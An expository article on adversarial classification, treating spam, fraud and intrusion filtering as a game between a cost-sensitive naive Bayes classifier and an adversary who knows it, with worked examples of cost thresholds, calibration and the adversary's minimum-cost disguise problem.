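# Adversarial classification as a game between a cost-sensitive classifier and an adversary who knows the model

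## The players, their costs and what each knows

Adversarial classification is the problem of sorting items, such as emails, card payments or network connections, into malicious and innocent when the people behind the malicious ones can change them to avoid detection. The data a classifier receives after its launch depend partly on the classifier itself, because spammers, fraudsters and intruders adapt to it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the problem its first formal treatment, as a game between two players who each weigh gains against costs.

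Their main example was spam, where early filters had worked very well. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on 1,538 messages. Such a classifier estimates how often each word or other feature occurs in junk and in legitimate mail, then multiplies those probabilities as if the features were independent within each class. The best version caught 98.3% of the junk in 251 later messages and flagged no legitimate mail. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Paul Graham reported that a similar filter on his own mail missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives (innocent items flagged as malicious).

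Senders then adapted, and Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, described their tricks: stray punctuation inside words ("v.ia.g.ra"), bogus formatting tags that split a word in two, and ordinary English words scattered through a message to make it look harmless. Added words helped only if the spammer chose them well. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalled a test he had run in which random words got only 0.04% of the altered spam delivered. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, instead picked words that are much more common in Reuters news articles than in spam, and estimated that adding 112 of them would get the median blocked message past a naive Bayes filter. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only about 30.

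### Why this is not ordinary drift

Mail changes for many reasons, most of them unrelated to filters. Fawcett's examples include the word "christmas", which surges late in the year, and the "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards that spammers advertised heavily in April 2003 and soon dropped. Researchers call this concept drift, a change over time in the joint distribution of items and classes. The usual remedy is to watch for the change and retrain the model on recent data.

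Dalvi and colleagues saw that learners built for concept drift fall short against spammers, because they allow the process that generates the data to change over time but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. If every mail provider had run a different filter in April 2003, the playing cards would still have gone on sale, and spam would have advertised them in much the same words. Spammers write "v.ia.g.ra", however, only because filters check for "viagra".

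*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) later put this distinction into notation. It calls change induced by the deployed model performative drift, and change from other sources intrinsic drift. In performative drift, the next distribution depends on the current model's parameters. The paper's examples include spam, fraud and malware detection. Both kinds of drift can occur at once, and an ordinary drift detector cannot tell them apart.

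*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) notes that in adversarial drift only the malicious items change, and they change in whatever direction makes the deployed classifier fail. The adversary may also try to evade the drift detector. If the drift depends on the classifier, then whoever designs the classifier has some control over which drifts can happen.

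Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining made their attacks less effective, and Graham-Cumming drew the same lesson from the published studies. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, treats the general case in which the deployed model determines the data distribution, and it includes strategic adaptation as a special case. Under strict assumptions, repeated retraining can converge to a stable model, which is one that is best for the data its own deployment produces. But some other model might lead to easier data and do better overall, and a procedure that only reacts to the last batch of mail is not designed to find it. To look for that model, a designer needs an account of how the adversary will respond, including what the adversary wants and what costs it faces.

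### The game of 2004

The game of Dalvi and colleagues has two players, the classifier and the adversary. "Classifier" here means the program together with the people who run it and bear the consequences of its mistakes. An item x is a list of features (x_1, …, x_n). For an email, each feature might record whether a certain word is present. Every item is either malicious (positive, +) or innocent (negative, −). Innocent items are drawn independently from the distribution P(x|−), and malicious items from P(x|+).

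The classifier uses a training set to learn a function C that predicts the class of any item. The adversary chooses a function A that changes an item x into x′ = A(x) before it reaches the classifier. The adversary can change only malicious items, so A(x) = x whenever x is innocent. Four sets of numbers define the players' preferences.

- V_i is the measurement cost, which the classifier pays to observe feature i. For email it is close to nothing. In counter-terrorism, another of the paper's examples, a measurement can take large numbers of staff and expensive equipment, so the classifier may choose to leave some features unmeasured.
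- U_C(predicted, true) is the classifier's utility when an item of a given true class receives a given prediction. Correct predictions normally have positive utility. U_C(+, −), a false positive, and U_C(−, +), a missed malicious item, are normally negative.
- W_i(x_i, x_i′) is the adversary's cost of changing feature i from one value to another. Leaving a feature alone costs nothing. The modification cost of a whole item, W(x, x′), is the sum over its features.
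- U_A(predicted, true) is the adversary's utility. It is positive for a malicious item that passes as innocent and normally negative for one that the classifier catches. Innocent items bring the adversary zero whatever their fate.

The classifier picks C to maximise its expected utility:

U_C = Σ P(x, y) · [ U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ V_i ]

The outer sum runs over every pair of an original item x and a true class y, and the inner sum runs over the features that the classifier measures. For each pair, the adversary can alter the item before the classifier predicts its class. The formula takes the value of that prediction given the true class, subtracts the cost of the measurements, weights the result by the probability of the item, and adds up the weighted results.

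The adversary's formula has the same shape:

U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

For each item, the adversary's net gain is what it gains or loses from the classifier's prediction on the modified version, minus the cost of the modification. Its expected utility is the sum of these net gains, each weighted by the item's probability.

The W term limits how far the adversary will go to disguise an item. A successful disguise gets a item delivered that would otherwise be caught, so it is worth U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +) to the adversary. If every disguise that works costs more than that, the adversary sends the item unchanged and the classifier catches it. An item that already passes needs no disguise. For a spammer, much of the cost is the damage to the message, since an email altered so much that it no longer sells the product is not worth delivering.

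The definition excludes some real attacks because its adversary changes items only after training and wants only to get malicious ones through. Graham-Cumming describes a test in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, because the filter had learned to associate ordinary words with spam. Modeling an adversary who wants such false positives requires a different U_A and must allow the adversary to alter the training data. Dalvi and colleagues name deliberate false positives as a possible extension.

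### Best responses and equilibria

A strategy in this game is a complete plan. The classifier's strategy gives a prediction for every possible item, and the adversary's gives a modification (or none) for every malicious item. Game theory has several ways to define a good choice of strategy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) compares its version of the problem to an older game between a customs inspector and a smuggler, and a simplified border crossing is enough to introduce the terms.

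Suppose the crossing has two lanes and the inspector has time to search only one. If the inspector always searches the left lane, the smuggler does best to take the right. That is the smuggler's best response, the strategy that gives a player the most when the other player's strategy is fixed. If the smuggler always takes the right lane, the inspector's best response is to search it. The smuggler then prefers the left lane, and so on without end.

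A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The crossing has no equilibrium with fixed lanes, because one of the two players always wants to switch. It has one in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If both toss a fair coin, the smuggler has a 50% risk of being caught in either lane and the inspector has a 50% chance of a catch in either, so neither can do better by changing strategy.

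So far, neither player has known the other's choice in advance. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, one player commits first, expecting the other to see the commitment and best respond. An inspector who announces that he will always search the left lane catches nobody, but he still catches half if he announces that a coin toss will decide the lane and keeps each result secret until the search.

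Whether to model the game as leader-follower or simultaneous depends largely on what the adversary can see. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) recommend the leader-follower model when the adversary has full information about the deployed classifier. They think this assumption is usually too pessimistic, because email providers and card companies do not publish a full account of their defences, so they study simultaneous moves instead. The choice matters little in some games, such as the one in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), where the defender's strategy guards against the worst case under either model.

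The 2004 paper mostly uses neither equilibrium. Its classifier starts out as if nobody were tampering with the data, the adversary plays a best response to that classifier, and the classifier then plays a best response to the adversary's changes. Dritsoula and colleagues object that each player adapts only once. This is accurate, but Dalvi and colleagues chose this sequence because they thought it was closer to how such contests go in practice.

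### Why one side's gain is not the other's loss

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. Much early work on robust classifiers assumed this because it lets the designer prepare for the worst that any adversary could do. The assumption rarely matches the motives of real adversaries. As Brückner and colleagues point out, a fraudster who exploits stolen account details wants profit. That is not the inverse of an email provider's aim, which is to catch nearly all spam with almost no false positives. A bank that blocks an honest customer's card loses by it, but no fraudster gains. The bank also doesn't gain what a fraudster spends on avoiding detection.

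False alarms are the lesser difficulty, because the adversary cannot alter innocent items and so cannot change what false alarms cost the classifier. Adding that cost to the adversary's payoff would bring the game closer to zero-sum without changing any of the adversary's best responses. Dritsoula and colleagues define the defender's payoff as the attacker's loss minus the cost of false alarms, so they can analyse their nonzero-sum game through an equivalent zero-sum one.

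The worst-case assumption does more harm when it ignores what a spammer loses by disguising a message. An adversary who cared only about making the classifier fail would keep rewriting a message even after it no longer advertised anything. A filter designed for such an adversary gives up accuracy to stop disguises that no spammer would find worthwhile. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) argues on similar grounds that flexible utilities better describe how classifier and adversary interact.

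If a bank has to reimburse its customers, however, the thief gains all or some fraction of what the bank loses. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers* makes this argument for certain kinds of fraud, and notes that its zero-sum reasoning still holds when the two amounts differ by a constant factor.

### Three things an adversary may know

"The adversary knows the classifier" can mean several things, and papers do not always separate them.

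Knowing the model can mean knowing the classifier's form, for example that the filter is naive Bayes with words as features. Graham published his algorithm with code, and held that anyone who proposes a filter must be able to say how well it would work if spammers knew exactly how it worked.

An adversary who knows the form of a classifier may still not know its fitted parameters, which in a naive Bayes filter are the probabilities attached to each word. Graham wanted every user to have a separate set, learned from that user's own mail. In his mail "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was strong evidence that a message was legitimate, but in someone else's it might mean nothing. Lowd and Meek note that an attacker with the exact training data and configuration could reproduce the weights of a naive Bayes filter. Without them, an attacker can still approximate the weights from public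 text but has to add more words to a message, an estimated 112 to 257 depending on the collection, compared with 30 for attackers who could query the filter and so learn about its parameters directly.

Knowing U_C helps the adversary because the classifier's costs set the threshold at which it flags an item. The classifier needs W and U_A to predict which disguises are worth using. Each player can know the other's costs without knowing the other's move. In the game of Brückner and colleagues, both players know both cost functions and the available actions, which they call complete information. But the players act simultaneously, so the adversary must choose its move before it can see the fitted weights.

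Dalvi and colleagues assume all three kinds of knowledge. Under their complete-information assumption, both players know V_i, W_i, U_C and U_A, as well as the naive Bayes model's chosen features and every estimated probability. They concede that this is unlikely in practice, but reply that each side can usually make a rough guess. Their open problems include games in which the players do not know each other's parameters, or the adversary does not know the exact form of the classifier. Games with this kind of partial knowledge came later. The paper also assumes that the adversary believes the classifier is unaware of its presence, so the adversary can know every number in the model and still be wrong about what the classifier will do next.

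### The three-word filter

A small invented example makes the later steps easy to check by hand. The filter looks at three words and records only whether each is present, so it can tell apart just eight kinds of message. Half of all mail is spam. The words occur with these probabilities:

| Word | In spam | In innocent mail |
|---|---|---|
| free | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| meeting | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| thanks | 0.2 | 0.4 |

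The filter is naive Bayes and treats the words as independent within each class. Measuring them costs nothing. Both players know all the numbers, as in the 2004 game. The classifier's utilities are one of the settings that Dalvi and colleagues used in their spam experiments, where a false positive is ten times as bad as a missed spam. The utilities for an unmodified message are:

| Outcome | Classifier | Adversary | Sum |
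|---|---|---|---|
| Spam flagged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Innocent mail flagged | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Innocent mail delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two players' payoffs add up to different totals in different rows, so one player's gain is not the other's loss. The adversary's payoff for a flagged spam is zero here, as in the 2004 experiments, although in the general definition it is expected to be negative. The decision to disguise a spam depends only on the difference between the adversary's payoffs for delivery and capture, which is 1.5 here.

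The adversary can add any of the three words that a spam message lacks, at a cost of 1 each. It cannot delete a word already there, such as "free", on the reasoning that the original text carries the sales pitch. If the message gets through, the adversary makes a profit of 0.5 after adding one word but a loss of 0.5 after adding two, so it never adds more than one.

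## How costs set the prediction rule

Dalvi and colleagues first work out how the classifier should predict when nobody alters the data. This is the rule that the adversary will later try to beat. The classifier does not know the true class of an item x, but it can estimate the probability of each class and weigh the consequences of each prediction. The conditional utility of a prediction is its expected utility for that one item, averaged over the two classes the item might belong to:

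U(prediction | x) = P(+|x) · U_C(prediction, +) + P(−|x) · U_C(prediction, −)

The best prediction is the class with the higher conditional utility, which may not be the more probable class. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

### The odds threshold

Flagging an item beats passing it when

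P(+|x) · U_C(+,+) + P(−|x) · U_C(+,−) > P(+|x) · U_C(−,+) + P(−|x) · U_C(−,−)

Moving the terms for malicious items to the left and those for innocent items to the right gives

P(+|x) · [U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)] > P(−|x) · [U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)]

and dividing gives the rule:

P(+|x) / P(−|x) > [U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)] / [U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)]

The left side is the odds that the item is malicious. The right side is the odds threshold, which depends only on the classifier's utilities. Its numerator is the loss from flagging an innocent item instead of passing it, and its denominator is the loss from passing a malicious item instead of flagging it. The division assumes that both losses are positive, meaning that a correct prediction is always better than a wrong one. If catching a malicious item is worth no more than missing it, the classifier should never flag anything.

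In the three-word filter, the threshold is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. Odds of 5.5 correspond to a probability of 5.5/6.5, or about 0.846, so the filter delivers a message that is 80% likely to be spam.

The threshold depends only on the two differences, so adding the same amount to both utilities for innocent items changes the totals but not the threshold. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in the cost matrix published with a German credit dataset. The matrix lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, even though the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The matrix gives the right threshold for refusing a loan but misstates the bank's total earnings, which matters when comparing groups of customers.

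### Naive Bayes and the gap

A naive Bayes classifier gets the odds by multiplication:

P(+|x) / P(−|x) = P(+)/P(−) × P(x_1|+)/P(x_1|−) × … × P(x_n|+)/P(x_n|−)

The first factor is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the classifier has looked at any feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each feature contributes its own log-odds, ln [P(x_i|+)/P(x_i|−)]. A positive contribution is evidence that the item is malicious and a negative one is evidence that it is innocent. The gap is the distance between the total and the threshold:

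gap(x) = ln [P(+|x)/P(−|x)] − ln(threshold)

The classifier flags x when the gap is positive. (The summary of notation in the 2004 paper leaves out the logarithm of the threshold, but the main text has it right.)

In the three-word filter, an absent word is evidence too:

| Word | Log-odds if present | Log-odds if absent |
|---|---|---|
| free | 2.08 | −1.50 |
| meeting | −1.61 | 0.59 |
| thanks | −0.69 | 0.29 |

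Half the mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. A message with "free" and neither of the other words has log-odds of 2.08 + 0.59 + 0.29, or about 2.95 before rounding. That corresponds to odds of 19.2. The logarithm of the threshold is 1.70, which leaves a gap of 1.25. The same calculation for all eight kinds of message gives:

| Words present | Share of spam | Share of innocent mail | Odds of spam | Gap | Prediction |
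|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.576 | 0.030 | 19.2 | 1.25 | flag |
| free, thanks | 0.144 | 0.020 | 7.2 | 0.27 | flag |
| free, meeting | 0.064 | 0.030 | 2.13 | −0.95 | pass |
| all three | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.80 | −1.93 | pass |
| none | 0.144 | 0.270 | 0.53 | −2.33 | pass |
| thanks | 0.036 | 0.180 | 0.20 | −3.31 | pass |
| meeting | 0.016 | 0.270 | 0.06 | −4.53 | pass |
| meeting, thanks | 0.004 | 0.180 | 0.02 | −5.51 | pass |

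The filter flags 72% of spam and 5% of innocent mail. Its average utility is therefore 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 per spam message and 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 per innocent message. Since half the mail is spam, its average utility across all mail is 0.445 per message.

A filter that simply chose the more probable class would also flag messages with "free" and "meeting". It would classify 85.2% of messages correctly instead of 83.5%, but it would earn only 0.344 because more of its mistakes would be false positives.

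### Raising the penalty

If the penalty for a false positive rises from 10 to 100, the threshold rises from 5.5 to 101/2 = 50.5. No message in the example has odds that high, so the filter flags nothing. It gains 1 on every innocent message and loses 1 on every spam, for an average of 0, while the old rule would lose an average of 1.805 per message. As the penalty grows, the filter first stops flagging messages that contain both "free" and "thanks", at a penalty of 13.4, and then those with "free" alone, at 37.4.

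A real filter uses many more words, so its odds take many more values and its decisions change more gradually as the penalty for flagging a legitimate message rises. Dalvi and colleagues tried penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, reasoning that one delivered spam hardly matters while a lost legitimate email can be disastrous. With no adversary present, their naive Bayes filter missed 94, 124 and 165 spams. It flagged two legitimate messages at the lowest penalty and one at each of the others. The threshold rose 91-fold from the lowest penalty to the highest, but the number of missed spams less than doubled. This is probably in part because naive Bayes tends to give extreme odds, which leaves few messages between the two thresholds.

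### Paying for measurements

So far we have assumed that the filter reads every word at no cost. If observing feature i costs V_i, the classifier should measure it only when doing so raises expected utility by more than V_i. A feature's value depends on which others the classifier already measures, so finding the best set can require checking exponentially many combinations of features.

The three-word filter is a small example. If it reads no words, it flags nothing and its utility is 0. Reading only "free" raises the utility to 0.25. Reading only "meeting" adds nothing, because the word's absence raises the odds only to 1.8, but reading it along with "free" raises the utility to the full 0.445. Adding "thanks" doesn't change the utility, because the filter still flags exactly the messages that contain "free" and lack "meeting". If reading a word had any cost, the filter should ignore "thanks".

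Dalvi and colleagues use greedy forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that improves utility most. Here it would pick "free", then "meeting", and stop. With a false-positive penalty of 20, however, the threshold is 10.5, and no single word raises the odds that high ("free" alone reaches 8). A greedy search that stops when no single addition helps would then end with no features and a utility of 0, although "free" and "meeting" together would give 0.195 and all three words 0.261.

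A classifier can also measure different features for different items. At the original penalty, the three-word filter could check for "free" first and look for "meeting" only in the 45% of messages that contain "free". The 2004 definition allows this, but the paper does not explore it, and its spam experiments do not test measurement costs.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The prediction rule compares the classifier's probabilities with a threshold, so their values have to be accurate. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items it gives an 80% probability of being malicious really are malicious. The three-word filter is calibrated because its words were constructed to be independent within each class, unlike the words in real mail.

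Suppose the filter also checks for a fourth word, "offer", which occurs in exactly the messages that contain "free". The new word adds no information, but naive Bayes treats it as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by 8 a second time. For a message with "free" and "meeting", it now computes odds of 17.1, when the true odds are still 2.13. For one that also has "thanks", it computes 6.4 instead of 0.8. The filter flags both messages, and its utility drops from 0.445 to 0.25.

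Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, say that naive Bayes scores are generally too extreme because features tend to be positively correlated. The scores still tend to rank items well. In the four-word example, the eight kinds of message keep their order, and raising the threshold from 5.5 to 44 restores the original decisions. Elkan therefore recommends finding the threshold for naive Bayes by experiment.

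The other remedy is to correct the probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted their training examples by score, divided them into ten equal bins, and replaced each score with the actual share of positives in its bin. Their task was to choose which of a charity's past donors should get a letter costing $0.68. Decisions based on raw naive Bayes scores raised $9,531 on the test data, less than the $10,560 from writing to everyone. After binning, the same classifier raised $14,642.

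*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the loss when miscalibration puts a group of items on the wrong side of the threshold. The loss per item is the sum of the two utility differences times the distance between the group's true probability and the threshold probability. For the three-word filter, the sum is 11 + 2 = 13 and the threshold is 0.846. If the filter gives some messages a probability of 0.9 but only 70% of them are spam, flagging them loses 13 × (0.846 − 0.7) = 1.9 per message compared with letting them through. If 88% of them are spam, the filter's probability is still wrong, but the loss is zero because 88% is also above the threshold and flagging them is the right decision.

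This explains a result from the same paper's experiments on hate-speech detection, which covered six pre-trained models and 14 datasets. Standard measures of calibration error barely predicted how much utility recalibration would add, while an estimate based on the formula predicted it well. The paper also proves that no rule using only the scores does better than recalibrating them and then applying the cost threshold. But no correction to the scores can separate two messages that have the same score but different true probabilities.

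### Calibration in neural networks

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that the neural networks of that time were well calibrated, unlike naive Bayes. Later networks tend to be overconfident. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, studied how this overconfidence affects cost-based predictions, using image classifiers already trained to resist manipulated inputs. They designated 100 of 1,000 image classes as sensitive and set the cost of mistaking a sensitive image for an ordinary one at 200 and the cost of the reverse error at 5.

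Choosing the prediction with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one cut the average cost on unaltered images from 6.47 to 2.38, while accuracy fell from 68.3% to 61.2%. Temperature scaling, which calibrates the network by dividing its raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, then reduced the calibration error from 0.055 to 0.016. But the average cost fell only slightly, to 2.35, and accuracy fell further, to 57.5%. The network was already fairly well calibrated, so there was little to gain.

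Improving a classifier's probabilities on ordinary data does not always make it safer on data that someone has altered. Calibration reduced the average cost from 4.16 to 3.39 under manipulations designed to raise the expected cost, when the attacker also used calibrated probabilities. But it raised the cost from about 2.9 to 3.2 when the manipulations pushed images toward a chosen wrong class.

Elkan advised against relying on building the costs into training, and recommended learning from the data as they are and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. For naive Bayes, giving innocent mail 5.5 times its normal weight in training only divides the prior odds of spam by 5.5, which leads to the same decisions as raising the threshold on the odds of spam from 1 to 5.5. Weighting can harm neural networks. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks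 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with missed cases weighted 99 to 1. Networks trained without the weights, whose predictions were adjusted afterwards, did better on the weighted objective in every run and at every stage of training. The paper's explanation is that heavy weights push all the predictions up, so telling cases apart improves the weighted objective less. Keeping costs out of training also makes a calibrated model reusable, because its users know how to move the threshold when the costs or the class balance change, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out.

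High accuracy does not guarantee usable probabilities in newer systems either. *TypedBench* (2026) tested models that return a probability for each option the user supplies. In one task, models assigned priorities to tickets, and setting a priority too low cost more than setting it too high. Basing decisions on the probabilities instead of taking the top answer raised costs for the two most accurate models but lowered them for weaker ones.

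Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, examined two families of such models and found a more basic obstacle in one available only as an online service. It rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and in about three quarters of its answers it assigns exactly 1.00 to one option. With a false-positive penalty of 1,000, the three-word filter's threshold would be a probability of 0.998, so the unrounded probability behind a 1.00 could lie on either side of it.

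Brom and Weigang also tested whether calibration carries over to new data. They set a confidence cutoff on English text so that answers above it would be at least 95% accurate. The same cutoff met that target in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Spammers also change the data, choosing changes that bring a message's odds below the threshold.

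## How the adversary finds its cheapest disguise

An adversary who knows the filter's word probabilities and threshold can predict whether the filter will block any version of a message. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the adversary expects the classifier to keep its cost-based rule because it believes the classifier is unaware of the adversary. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek study adversaries who do not know the model and must learn about it by sending test messages.

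While the classifier's rule stays fixed, the outcome for one message does not affect the outcome for any other. The adversary can therefore maximise its total expected utility by making the best choice for each message separately.

The cheapest modified version that the classifier will pass as innocent is the message's minimum cost camouflage, or MCC(x). The adversary's best response is

A(x) = MCC(x) if gap(x) > 0 and W(x, MCC(x)) < U_A(−,+) − U_A(+,+)

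A(x) = x otherwise

The right side of the cost condition, 1.5 in the three-word filter, acts as the adversary's budget. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes the adversary's behaviour in the same way, as minimising cost under a budget constraint.

They also define a second kind of attacker, who wants the message to look as innocent as possible and trades this off against cost. The adversary in the 2004 paper gains nothing from making a message look more innocent than it needs to, so it may stop changing the message as soon as it passes the classifier. An adversary who was unsure of the exact threshold would have reason to make further changes as a safety margin.

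### The integer program

Because naive Bayes adds up the features' log-odds, a change to one feature has the same effect whatever the others are. Let LO(x_i) be the contribution of feature i when its value is x_i. Changing that value to x_i′ lowers the message's log-odds by

ΔLO(i, x_i′) = LO(x_i) − LO(x_i′)

In the three-word filter, adding "meeting" changes the word's contribution from 0.59 (absent) to −1.61 (present), a drop of 2.20. Adding "thanks" gives a drop of 0.98.

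For each feature i and each new value x_i′, let δ(i, x_i′) be 1 if the adversary makes that change and 0 if it does not. Finding the cheapest disguise is then an integer program, meaning an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

minimise Σ_i Σ_{x_i′} W_i(x_i, x_i′) · δ(i, x_i′)

subject to Σ_i Σ_{x_i′} ΔLO(i, x_i′) · δ(i, x_i′) ≥ gap(x)

and Σ_{x_i′} δ(i, x_i′) ≤ 1 for every feature i

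The constraint on the gap requires the drops to add up to at least the message's original gap. This brings the new gap to zero or below, and the classifier flags only messages with a positive gap. The other constraint prevents a feature from taking two new values at once, which matters when features have more than two possible values. For example, if each feature is the word at a certain position, the adversary can replace "cheap" with "inexpensive" or "affordable", but not both. The sums need to cover only the features that the classifier measures.

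For a message that contains only "free", the program has two variables, one for adding "meeting" and one for adding "thanks":

minimise δ_meeting + δ_thanks subject to 2.20 · δ_meeting + 0.98 · δ_thanks ≥ 1.25

Adding "meeting" satisfies the constraint at a cost of 1, and adding "thanks" alone does not.

The program assumes that the costs of separate changes add up. If the features record only which words are present, swapping a word for its synonym counts as a deletion plus an addition, even though the swap may hardly affect the sales pitch. Li and Vorobeychik propose a cost function that accounts for such substitutions.

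### Why the problem is NP-hard

The difficulty is that a spammer must add whole words. Lowd and Meek show that if features vary continuously and costs are proportional to the size of the change, the adversary needs to change only the feature with the largest effect per unit of cost. With whole words, the one with the best ratio of effect to cost may change the score too little or far more than necessary, and some other combination may cost less.

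Dalvi and colleagues note that the knapsack problem reduces to the adversary's problem. In the yes-or-no version of the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to decide whether some set of items weighs at most C and is worth at least V. We can turn each item into a word that the message lacks, with the item's weight as the cost of adding the word and its value as the drop in log-odds. We then give the message a gap of V. Adding a set of words gets the message through at a cost of at most C exactly when the matching items meet both conditions. A fast method for finding the cheapest disguise would therefore solve this version of the knapsack problem too.

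The knapsack problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Finding one would prove that P = NP, which means that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026, and most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

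The adversary's version, finding the lowest-cost set that reaches a required total, is called the minimum knapsack problem. Bentz and Le Bodic (2016) point out in *A note on "Approximation schemes for a subclass of subset selection problems"* that the two versions are equivalent when the solution has to be exact.

The reduction takes the drops in log-odds as given, but a naive Bayes filter computes them from probabilities. An item with a value of 1,000 would become a word that divides the odds by e^1000, a number with 435 digits. The knapsack problem is hard only when its numbers are very large, so writing the values as exponents could make a short problem so long that the reduction would no longer show that the adversary's problem is hard.

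In *The Product Knapsack Problem*, Pferschy, Schauer and Thielen (2019) found this flaw in an earlier proof about a knapsack whose values are multiplied instead of added. The adversary's problem takes this form when written in odds instead of log-odds. Each added word divides the odds by some factor, and the product of these factors must be large enough to bring the odds down to the threshold.

Their own proof starts from a different hard problem, splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal products. Each number becomes an item whose value is the number itself and whose weight is the number's logarithm, multiplied by a large constant and rounded down. The weight limit is half the sum of the logarithms, multiplied by the same constant, and the required product is the square root of the whole list's product. The limit is so tight that a set of items can reach the required product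 only by matching it exactly, which gives the equal split.

These items are easy to turn into words. If a word occurs in half of innocent mail and in one of every a + 1 spam messages, adding it divides the odds by exactly a. For example, "meeting" occurs in half of innocent mail and a tenth of spam, so adding it divides the odds by 9. The adversary's problem is therefore NP-hard even when the inputs are ordinary probabilities.

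### Solving it with rounded log-odds

This kind of hardness matters little to a spammer, who does not need log-odds to hundreds of digits. Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to multiples of a small step and then use dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing and combining the answers to smaller versions of it.

Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by at least w steps when the adversary may change only the first i features. The procedure computes it as follows:

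1. If w is zero or less, the message already passes and the cost is 0.
2. If w is positive and i is 0, the adversary has no features left to change, so the cost is infinite.
3. Otherwise, the procedure tries each possible value x_i′ of feature i, including its current one. It skips any that would raise the log-odds, since these cost money and leave more for the other changes to do. It adds the cost of the change to the lowest cost of covering the remaining steps with the first i − 1 features.
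4. It keeps the cheapest option, along with its list of changes.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to the formula

F(i, w) = min over x_i′ of [ W_i(x_i, x_i′) + F(i − 1, w − ΔLO(i, x_i′)) ]

If G is the gap in rounded steps, the adversary needs F(n, G).

In the earlier example of a message with only "free", using steps of 0.1, the gap of 1.25 rounds up to 13 steps. The drops for "thanks" and "meeting", 0.981 and 2.197, round down to 9 and 21 steps. "Free" cannot change, so "thanks" is feature 1 and "meeting" is feature 2. If the adversary leaves out "meeting", it has to cover all 13 steps with "thanks", which covers only 9, so the cost is infinite. If it adds "meeting" at a cost of 1, the number of steps remaining is 13 − 21 = −8, so it needs no other change and the lowest cost is 1.

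Rounding the gap up and the drops down guarantees that any disguise the procedure finds will pass, but the procedure may miss a cheaper one that only just passes. For a disguise with k changes, the total rounding error is less than k + 1 steps, so the adversary can make this error as small as it likes by using finer steps.

The recursion can reach the same pair of i and w by many routes, so the program stores each answer the first time it computes it. The running time is then at most proportional to G times the total number of feature values. Suppose a message has a gap of 10 and lacks 1,000 words, each of which the adversary can add or leave out. With steps of 0.01, G is 1,000 and the features have 2,000 values in all, so the calculation takes around 2 million operations, compared with about 10^301 for checking every combination of words.

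An adversary can also round the costs and keep the log-odds exact. For the minimum knapsack problem, Bentz and Le Bodic give a method that finds a set costing at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in time proportional to n³/ε. Because the log-odds are exact, rounding cannot make the disguise fail, though it may cost slightly more than the minimum.

If the costs are already small whole numbers, the adversary can skip the rounding and compute the largest possible drop for each total cost up to its budget. Pferschy and colleagues describe an exact method of this kind for the product knapsack. It takes time proportional to the number of items times the weight limit. In one of the 2004 experiments, each added character cost 0.1 and the budget was 20, so the calculation would have needed only 200 cost levels.

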